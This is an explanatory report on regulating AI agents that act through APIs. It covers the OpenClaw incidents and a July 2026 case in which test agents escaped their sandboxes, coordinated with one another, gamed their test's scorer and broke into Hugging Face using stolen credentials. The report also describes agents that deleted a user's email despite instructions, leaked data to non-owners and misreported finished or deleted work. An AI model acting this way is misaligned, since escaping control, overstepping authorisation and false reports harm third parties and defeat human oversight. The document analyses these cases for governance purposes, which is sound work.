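# Whether AI agents that call APIs can be regulated, and the control mechanisms proposed

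## How an agent acts through APIs, and where a rule could apply

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. For example, an agent can book a flight, pay for it and add it to the traveller's calendar, while a chatbot can only describe the flights available. Computer scientists have built simpler software agents for decades. The present kind dates from 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI added a little software to ordinary language models and gave them goals to pursue. Those early agents mostly got stuck, but Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, took them as proof that the gap between writing text and taking actions "may be much smaller than previously assumed".

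Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can regulate AI agents. Some argue that software able to do most of what a person can do at a computer will evade any rule. Others reply that an agent needs a model, a machine to run on, money, and services that accept its requests, and that someone the law can reach usually controls each of these. Knowing the mechanics of how an agent acts helps in judging between these views.

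### From text to action

A language model produces text. To turn that text into a booking or a bank transfer, other software has to pass it on in a format that the airline's or bank's computers accept. This format is called an application programming interface (API), and one program uses it to request information or action from another. Programs need such formats because they run separately, even on the same laptop, and cannot read one another's memory. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an email program that adds an accepted invitation to a calendar. The email program sends the title, date and duration in the format that the calendar program expects, and gets back an acknowledgement or an error.

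In ordinary software a programmer learns the API and writes the call into the program beforehand. In an agent, the model composes the call during the task, from a description. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers from the company behind ChatGPT, takes a weather lookup as its example. Someone asks about the weather in Paris. The software around the model sends it that question together with a description of each tool it may use. The description of the weather tool gives its name, a line on what it does, and the details it needs, here a place and a unit of temperature. If the question calls for the tool, the model's output is a tool call, a structured request that looks roughly like this:

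```
{"tool": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris", "units": "celsius"}}
```

The request is still only text, and no lookup has happened yet. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, reads the request, sends it to the weather service's API, and receives an answer of, say, 25 degrees. It adds the answer to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model then writes a sentence for the user. In a longer task, this cycle repeats, with each result added to the text the model uses to write its next request, until the model's output contains no more tool calls.

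Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and result, but not its code. So in every cycle, after the model requests an action and before anything is done, software outside the model determines what happens next. This software is usually run by the operator, the person or firm that starts the agent and gives it its tools. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and caps the number of rounds before the loop pauses.

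Unlike a weather lookup, a purchase changes something in the world, and Desai and Riedl trace a hypothetical one call by call. A customer named Marla asks Orion, an agent operated by a web search company, for the best phonograph under $500. Orion calls a search API and then the product APIs of several shops, and recommends a model that costs $399 plus tax from a shop named Yangtze. So far, the calls have only retrieved information. Marla agrees, and Orion calls Yangtze's purchase API with her card details. Yangtze's system calls the bank's API, the bank adds the debt to Marla's account and sends the money, and a warehouse ships the phonograph. Orion receives a confirmation number and a tracking number.

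The debt, the payment and the parcel are side effects, which are lasting changes that a tool call makes outside the agent. The model writes the purchase in much the same form as the weather lookup, as a tool's name followed by some details. The purchase has lasting effects only because of what the system receiving the call does.

Two recent studies give some idea of how often agents take such actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from public repositories, all built for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show what programmers installed, but are weaker evidence of what their agents then did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy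 in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actual tool calls. Only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are reassuring but uncertain, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the company could not tell whether a given financial trade was real or part of a test.

Yangtze's system also requires a credential for Marla's purchase, meaning a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. Many services issue an "API key", typically, as Desai and Riedl note, to people who have opened an account and verified an email address or a credit card. Agents often run into this requirement. Anthropic found that when Claude Code, its programming agent, stopped work on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access.

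### A fixed list of tools, or a browser and a terminal

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent three tools, one to look up orders, one to look up deliveries and one to issue refunds. The agent can do only those three things, so anyone writing a rule for it can start with that list. The shop can also restrict how the agent uses each tool. OpenAI advises programmers not to have the model fill in values their code already has, so the refund tool can take the order number directly from the shop's records. The model can then trigger a refund but cannot choose which order it applies to.

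An agent's list of tools gives almost no idea of what it will do if the list includes code execution, which runs whatever program the model writes, or a terminal, or control of a browser. Each of these counts as a single tool, but a program can call any API that the machine can reach, and a browser can open any page that a person could open. Desai and Riedl argue that APIs restrain agents well in commerce, but they accept that an agent with control of the screen no longer needs to know about a service in advance. A terminal allows even more, since it accepts any command a person could type. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, works this way.

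Toner and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2024, between an assistant confined to a dedicated set of APIs and one with free access to the open internet. Since then, use has shifted towards more open access. Stein classed about 86% of the published tools as narrow, but programmers increasingly download the general-purpose ones, whose share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the sixteen months. Of those downloads, 94% were of tools that could act as well as read.

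The border is also becoming less clear. OpenAI lets its newer models search a large catalogue of tools and load them during a task. Coding agents also increasingly help write tools. Stein found traces of AI assistance in 6% of the new tool packages published in January 2025 and in 62% of those published in February 2026. Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents come to build their own as they need them.

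Much of the dispute about regulation arises because writers have different kinds of agent in mind. The operator of the shop's agent can enforce the rule "this agent may not transfer money" by leaving out one tool. For an agent with a browser, somebody has to work out which of several thousand clicks amounts to a transfer. Stein similarly contrasts a tool for sending cryptocurrency, which has a clear risk profile, with a browser, which can fetch the file the user needs or malware. Asking a person to review every doubtful step soon becomes arduous.

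### What a rule needs, and five places to apply it

Regulating an activity requires a duty, someone who bears it, a way to detect a breach, and a way to stop the act or sanction it afterwards. All four could be present in Marla's purchase. The search company that operates Orion might have a duty to ensure that the agent spends nothing above a set limit without the customer's consent. The bank's records, or an alert to Marla for any payment over $250, would reveal a breach, and the bank could decline the payment or reverse it later. Without the bank's records, Marla would have to trust the company to comply, and even with them, nobody could be pursued for a loss unless a company was responsible for the agent.

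A legislator can fasten such a rule at five places.

The developer, the company that trains the model, can train it to refuse certain requests. If it also runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor traffic and cut off a customer. But Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it sees individual tool calls without knowing what they add up to, and it may miss a human check that happens later in the customer's own systems. A duty to disclose would also apply to the developer, because outsiders see even less than it does. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a public index of 67 agents in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an outside safety evaluation.

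The operator makes most of the practical choices, including which tools and credentials the agent gets and how much it may do without asking. The operator may be a firm with customers, like Orion's search company, or a single programmer. These choices can change with experience. Claude Code by default asks its user to approve each action, but Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. A law requiring approval of every step would forbid the way many of them now work.

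A rule could also apply to the service on which the agent acts, such as a website, bank, platform or program. The service can require a credential, limit the number of requests per hour, refuse a call, or withdraw the agent's key, all without access to the model.

Computing and payment providers supply resources that an agent consumes. The operator often rents the machine the agent runs on from a cloud company, which can switch it off. Purchases pass through a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency system. Cryptocurrency systems worry financial regulators most because they offer less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a payment. Stein counted 47 public tool packages able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

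Finally, a rule can apply to an action, whoever performs it. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a human to authenticate large financial transfers or legal registrations. Kolt lists human approval for certain actions among the mechanisms that computer scientists have explored, along with automatic monitoring and shutdown. Such a check would take place after the model requests an action and before the action is executed. An operator, developer or service would still have to run the check, so this place for a rule overlaps with the others. However, the law could name the dangerous action without deciding in advance which kinds of company or agent might attempt it.

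### Five reasons for doubt

People who think that agents will escape regulation give five grounds for it.

Most accounts begin with how open-ended an agent's actions are. An agent with a browser or a terminal can reach its goal by routes that no rule-maker foresaw, so a rule that forbids specific tools or steps leaves all the other routes open.

Agents are also easy to copy. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a person with suitable hardware can then run the agent at home. No company can withdraw that copy or see what it does.

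The third ground is that an agent can pass as a human user. Stein notes that agents that click through websites built for people are not easy to tell from human users. A service that mistakes an agent for a person cannot apply a rule about agents to it.

An agent can also act so quickly that it finishes a harmful series of actions before anyone reviews the first. Many agents may act at once, and Stein cites the fear of "agent bank runs", in which financial agents all withdraw deposits together and leave banks short of cash.

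Lastly, there may be nobody to hold liable. Software has no money to lose and, as Desai and Riedl point out, is not aware of penalties, so the threats that deter a human agent do not work on it. The loss has to fall on a user, a developer or some firm in between, and Kolt lists how to divide liability among them as an open legal question.

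## An open-source agent that anyone can run

OpenClaw is a good test of the worry about copying. The agent is free, and its open-source licence lets anyone download, change and pass on the code. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it as a weekend project and published the first version in November 2025.

### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is scaffolding without a model of its own. Its core program, the gateway, runs in the background on the user's machine and connects a language model of the user's choice to chat apps, stored notes and tools. If a user asks OpenClaw on WhatsApp to sort the morning's email, the gateway sends that message to the model, along with text files that set out the agent's role, its standing instructions and some facts about the user. The gateway then carries out the model's tool calls.

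*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of OpenClaw agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two features that make the software more independent than a chatbot with tools. By default, the gateway runs the model every thirty minutes with a checklist of things to attend to, even if nobody has sent a message. The agent can also edit its own files, including its standing instructions, so it can remove a rule such as "never delete anything" that its owner wrote there.

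By default, OpenClaw installed on a personal computer has access to all the files, credentials and services on the machine. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) noted that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life, where it can manage the inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the internet and write in chat apps. Owners therefore have a reason to grant the access that makes its mistakes more harmful.

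The software spread fast, although the available numbers measure interest better than use. Channel Africa reported that by mid-February 2026 more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 2 million had visited the project in a single week. One developer had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, which had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. In July, when OpenClaw announced its new foundation, it reported 4.5 million new "claws" every week. It did not define a claw, and many of them may have run only briefly. Franzen (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that the excitement had cooled substantially since a peak in March.

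Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would move to a foundation. That foundation is now a US non-profit with a paid staff, and OpenAI is a major donor. Steinberger still makes the decisions, especially the technical ones. He leads a team inside OpenAI that works on shared improvements.

### Deleted email and disclosed secrets

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. Krebs on Security recounts that she messaged it to stop, could not halt it from her phone, and had to run to the computer it was using. Her request for confirmation was only more text for the model to process. If the gateway had held each deletion until she approved it, the agent could not have deleted her emails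 without her approval, even if the model ignored her instruction.

Another owner, a student, told his agent to explore websites for agents and later discovered that it had set up a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches. Some people became operators without knowing it, when an attacker inserted OpenClaw into an official update of Cline, a coding assistant, and thousands of machines installed it with full system access. A law that puts duties on operators would do little in such cases, since these people never chose to run the agent.

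Many owners also left their agents reachable from the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of exposed control pages in a cursory search and warned that an intruder could read every credential the agent used. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a safety notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, cites monitoring data that put the number of exposed installations worldwide at more than 340,000. According to the notice, older versions accepted outside connections by default.

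Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks to look for failures. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine on a rented server, an email account, access to a group chat and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

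The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another disclosed the social security and bank account numbers of its owner, whom the team had invented for the test. The first agent also wiped its own email set-up to keep another researcher's secret. It reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's server. Agents also started background programs with no end point, reported the job done, and left the programs running at their owners' expense.

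These cases show that such failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to measure how often. Their set-up was also looser than the one OpenClaw recommends. They removed the default restrictions on tools and let strangers talk to the agents, against the project's security advice that an agent should not serve several users. The agents were less autonomous than their reputation suggests. They rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually came back to their owners for instructions, even after one owner had told his agent to act autonomously. They also needed a good deal of human help to set up their email accounts.

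The study also leaves open whether responsibility for the leaked bank details lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without sufficient safeguards. An owner might also blame the company that trained the model or the volunteers who wrote the gateway.

### The argument from copying

Requiring somebody to build in better limits would help, but Faisal Hoque, an entrepreneur and author, doubts that this can work for agents in general. In *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says the obstacle is that there is "no single point of development and usage". The companies that build agent platforms, the governments, and the many developers and users would all have to accept the same limits, which is unlikely. Hoque thinks a kill switch is possible for a particular application in a particular setting, but not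 for all AI.

If a court ordered OpenClaw's foundation to block any agent from deleting more than ten emails without approval, the licence would still allow anyone to take the code, remove the block and publish the result. Programmers had already made about 47,700 copies of the code on GitHub by early March 2026. People who installed an earlier version could also keep it. By this argument, the order would restrict only people who were willing to accept the block.

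That last group may be most of the users, though, and the argument is weaker for them. OpenClaw has a central organisation, a foundation in the United States with named staff, large donors and one person who makes the technical decisions. Far more people will use its default settings than will ever edit the code. The exposed installations suggest how much defaults matter, since it is unlikely that hundreds of thousands of owners all wanted strangers to be able to reach their agents. An order to change a default would help someone in Yue's position quite a lot, though it would not stop a determined criminal. Legislators can also put duties on those who supply or use a system, as the EU's AI Act does, even if the developer does not cooperate.

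### Refusing to supply the model

Every copy of OpenClaw needs a model, and many users rent one from a handful of companies. These companies can change the terms of access at short notice, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Until then, people could run OpenClaw all day on a $20-a-month Claude subscription. On a Friday evening, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools, starting the next day. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher.

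Anthropic wanted to save computing capacity. It never tried to stop people from using OpenClaw, and anyone who paid by usage could still connect it to Claude. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Steinberger shared workarounds, and some users looked into running models on their own machines. In May the company let subscribers use outside tools again, with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described angry customers who claimed to be switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of it.

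A model provider can change the terms for a whole class of agents within a day, faster than any regulator works. But if only one provider refuses, its customers can go to a competitor, so a rule meant to restrain OpenClaw would have to cover all the large providers at once. Such a rule could also cut off harmless users, because Anthropic sees mostly isolated requests and would find it much easier to block every OpenClaw user than to pick out the few whose agents were doing harm.

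### Models that no company can withdraw

A provider has no such control over an agent whose model runs on the owner's hardware. The chip company Nvidia now offers a package that installs OpenClaw and Nvidia's open models with a single command. OpenClaw advertises the result as a private agent that is always on. The package includes a security layer, but the owner controls the machine.

Whether this matters depends on how good the open-weight models are. One of them, Kimi K2.5, was good enough in February 2026 to run four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*, handling email, writing scripts and managing files, with the mistakes described above. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. The closed models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so models some months behind them can probably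 do most of what people want from OpenClaw, such as answering email, booking appointments and writing routine code. With a lag of that length, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is also likely to reach the open ones before a legislature has finished debating it.

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a laptop has, so many people pay hosting companies to run them. A government can order those companies to stop, but any company in any country can host a published model, so a regulator would have to reach many more firms than the few that control closed models.

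A government could instead try to stop developers from publishing the models. Most Chinese laboratories release open weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), and China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to the best systems with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. If China imposed such limits, newer models would become harder to obtain abroad, though a single laboratory that kept publishing strong models could supply everyone else. Copies already downloaded would keep working, and a ban on possessing them would be hard to enforce without searching private computers.

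Restrictions on closed models may also push people towards open ones. In June 2026, the US government briefly cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models. Lo (2026) argued in a newspaper column, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, that the move only drew the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives.

For an owner with good hardware, an open-weight model and some skill, the argument from copying holds. Neither the foundation nor a model provider can limit that person's agent. Governments can still regulate the owner, who lives in some jurisdiction and can be fined, unless the agent pays for its own computing and has no owner. They can also regulate the bank or the email company whose systems the agent uses.

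### Warnings, and a ban for state employees

Most governments that responded to OpenClaw gave advice. In February 2026, Thailand's cyber emergency team warned users in ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued a statement about the extensive permissions such tools may request, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) passed it on with its own warning. Singapore's media and digital development authority published IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study that applies the country's voluntary framework for agents. Two weeks later, Singapore's cybersecurity agency drew attention to the case study in CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which credits such agents with real productivity benefits but warns of serious risks.

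China went further in March 2026, when government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that some organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

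Chinese authorities issued recommendations to the general public. In an alert, the national cyber emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and noted that the major Chinese cloud platforms were all offering the agent at one click (China Daily, 2026). The industry ministry's vulnerability database then published "six dos and six don'ts", which include installing official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent only the permissions it needs (Caixin, *MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw*, 2026). Joint guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers followed later in March (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). They recommend that ordinary users put OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, according to *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers,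 developers*.

Meanwhile, other parts of the Chinese state were funding start-ups that built on OpenClaw, through grants from local governments (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that nearly 1,000 people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the technology company Tencent, where engineers installed the software on their laptops.

The ban had a fair chance of working inside offices, because an employer can inspect its own computers and block software on its own network. There is little evidence of how many employees complied. Outside offices the craze faded, but probably not mainly because of the warnings. Taipei Times (2026) reported that by April the small businesses that had charged people to install OpenClaw were charging them to remove it or to recover files it had deleted. In September, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) attributed the decline largely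 to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of the model behind it. By then the United States, which had no comparable ban, had more installations than China.

Cost thus seems to have discouraged more people than official advice did, which supports controlling agents through model providers, at least for users who rent access to a model. Commercial pressure has also changed the software. In August the project released version 2.0, which Franzen describes as a bid for business customers. It adds role-based permissions, approval controls, an audit log and stronger isolation from the rest of the machine, though the isolation is off by default.

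## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and who answers for it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets and AI models, including many open-weight models. OpenAI had trained the agents' models, started the agents on a test and supplied the computers they ran on. With one large American company as both developer and operator, the case is about as favourable to regulation as a serious incident could be, but OpenAI still lost control of the agents for more than a week.

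### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards that make its public products refuse such work. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. According to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the sandbox.

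Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 8 July an agent stuck on its task left a message where agents in other sandboxes could read it. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents had posted on what became a shared message board. Two days later an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers and ran their own programs on dozens of them.

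METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reported in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

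The researchers also looked for the agents' motives in the text that the models produce while working through a problem. Most often, agents joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already obtained the flag by cheating, but some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have earned them anything. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but the group continued.

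Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, reported the attack to law enforcement and, on 16 July, told the public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had worked out that AI agents were behind the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. OpenAI's security staff followed up an alert about their own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced the company's involvement on 21 July. According to the Free Systems newsletter article *The Agents are Escaping*, tracing the agents to OpenAI took ten days.

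The damage was limited for such a deep intrusion. The agents gained access to five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that other companies download. OpenAI stopped the test and delayed some of its training. OpenAI (2026) later added to its 21 July announcement that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, a research prototype it had never planned to release.

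### What each company could still control

The incident supports doubts about whether agents can be regulated. The agents escaped the isolation their developer had set up, then met Hugging Face's credential requirement with real credentials that belonged to other people. They also worked fast. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events, mostly from one weekend.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. It acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the company restarted its evaluations after repairs. California's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own monitoring detected it. On either account, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack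 while it was happening.

Although the agents ran commands on other companies' servers, the models composing those commands stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. Once its staff understood the situation, they could stop the runs and cut off access to the model without a court order or a search for copies. Nobody could do that to an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded. So OpenAI's main failure was not detecting what the agents were doing, and a law can require a company to monitor its own computers.

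Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing whose agents they were, and it shut them out several days before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. But it could not stop them from working elsewhere, and between 13 and 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. If there had been a quick way to trace the attack to OpenAI, it might have ended days earlier.

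Hugging Face's experience counts against relying on model providers to police agents. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The usual refusals did not hinder the attackers, whose models had reduced safeguards.

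### California's lawsuit

State governments reacted first. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General described the company's conduct as an imminent risk to their states. Alabama also subpoenaed the company, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

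California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke it by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests while providing neither. The second, the law of public nuisance, protects rights that a whole community shares and has traditionally been used against problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. Bonta applies it to OpenAI's testing, which he says endangers everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

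Neither claim depends on how much money Hugging Face lost. That suits this case, because the direct damage was fairly small and Hugging Face is working with OpenAI, the defendant. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI has given the company special access to its models for cyber defence. A private lawsuit might never have come, and without the state's lawsuit no court would have examined the incident.

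Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI has said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. Both can be true, and courts have long held people responsible for harm they did not direct, such as a bite from a dog they knew to be dangerous. The late May sighting helps California because it shows that people at OpenAI had seen similar behaviour about six weeks before the attack.

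California also cites OpenAI's admission to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI made only 27 of these incidents public. The count doesn't show how serious most of them were. OpenAI wrote in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but its review was still under way.

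OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him pointing to the technical and independent reports published since July, the stronger safeguards and the company's cooperation with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his allegation that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a good reason to write a rule for all of them, but it does not show that OpenAI was careful.

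Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer misled by a false promise as a violation. The orders probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could set conditions for how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents and punish the company for ignoring them. By early December, no court had ruled on the claims.

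### Negligence and strict liability

If Hugging Face sued for its own losses, it would probably allege negligence. A person or company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and harms them as a result. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

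Suppose a test has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, and better isolation would cost $2 million and cut that chance to 1%. The isolation prevents an expected $4 million of harm (4% of $100 million), which is twice its cost, so a company that skips it is negligent, even if its competitors skip it too. In an earlier case in 1932, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios, although most of the industry had none, and observed that a whole industry can take less care than it should.

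If the company pays for the isolation and the agents still get out, it owes nothing under negligence because it took reasonable care, and the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, the company owes the full $100 million however careful it was, so it has to count the remaining 1% risk as a $1 million cost of the test. It would then run the test only if the results were worth more than $3 million to it, compared with $2 million under negligence. Supporters like this because the company pays for the danger it creates. The main objection is that a company facing the whole risk may run too few of the tests that also benefit the public, such as those that reveal how dangerous a model is.

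Strict liability would also spare the victim from proving carelessness, which is difficult from outside the company. METR's researchers had unusually good access to the agents' records, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked. Most of what the public knows about those safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI. A victim suing for negligence would need to obtain the evidence through the court. Under strict liability, it would mainly have to show that OpenAI's agents caused the damage, which OpenAI has admitted.

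Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) already pleads both strict product liability and negligence against OpenAI. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, adds claims of deception and public nuisance, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Product liability normally covers products that a company has put on the market. Both suits concern a service that OpenAI offered to the public, but the main model in the July attack was an internal prototype. Hugging Face might argue instead that testing hacking agents is an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts impose strict liability for such activities, including blasting with explosives, but a court would first have to accept that testing hacking agents is comparable.

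*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), an article on the legal site Just Security, concludes that essential gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for model developers. The unreleased prototype shows how such a gap can arise. Another gap arises because many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time and the cost of the investigation. Developers can also often blame an operator. If a customer had rented the model and set up the faulty sandbox, OpenAI could have argued that the customer was careless, and the customer could have replied that no reasonable person would expect a rented model to attack strangers. In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it had no one else to blame.

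Criminal liability would be hard to establish because hacking offences generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. The agents pursued the attack deliberately in an everyday sense, but a court cannot convict them because they are software.

### Proposals in Congress

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the problem of intent at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he considered existing law quite adaptable. State tort law (which covers negligence and strict liability) and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could support civil cases against AI companies. He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

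Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, had announced his own bill the day before. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley regards agents as products whose makers should pay if they build one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room.

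Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, because it means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A court might find OpenAI negligent but not reckless in the July attack if the managers who restarted the evaluations really did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. In that case, Hawley's bill could add little to existing negligence law, and if it replaced that law, it would protect developers. Its advantage would be a single national rule that names both developers and users. The part on users could apply, for example, to an OpenClaw owner who removes the default restrictions and lets strangers give the agent orders.

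Most Republican senators on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. A rule that applied only once a company released a model would not have covered the prototype behind the July attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and the company said its invitation had arrived the previous Friday. On the eve of the hearing, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to layers of controls and audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but victims could not enforce it in court.

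Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards and guidelines for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling the agents on an organisation's network. A hospital could use these standards to list every agent running on its systems, including any hidden in a supplier's software, check who built each one, and cut off any that misbehaved.

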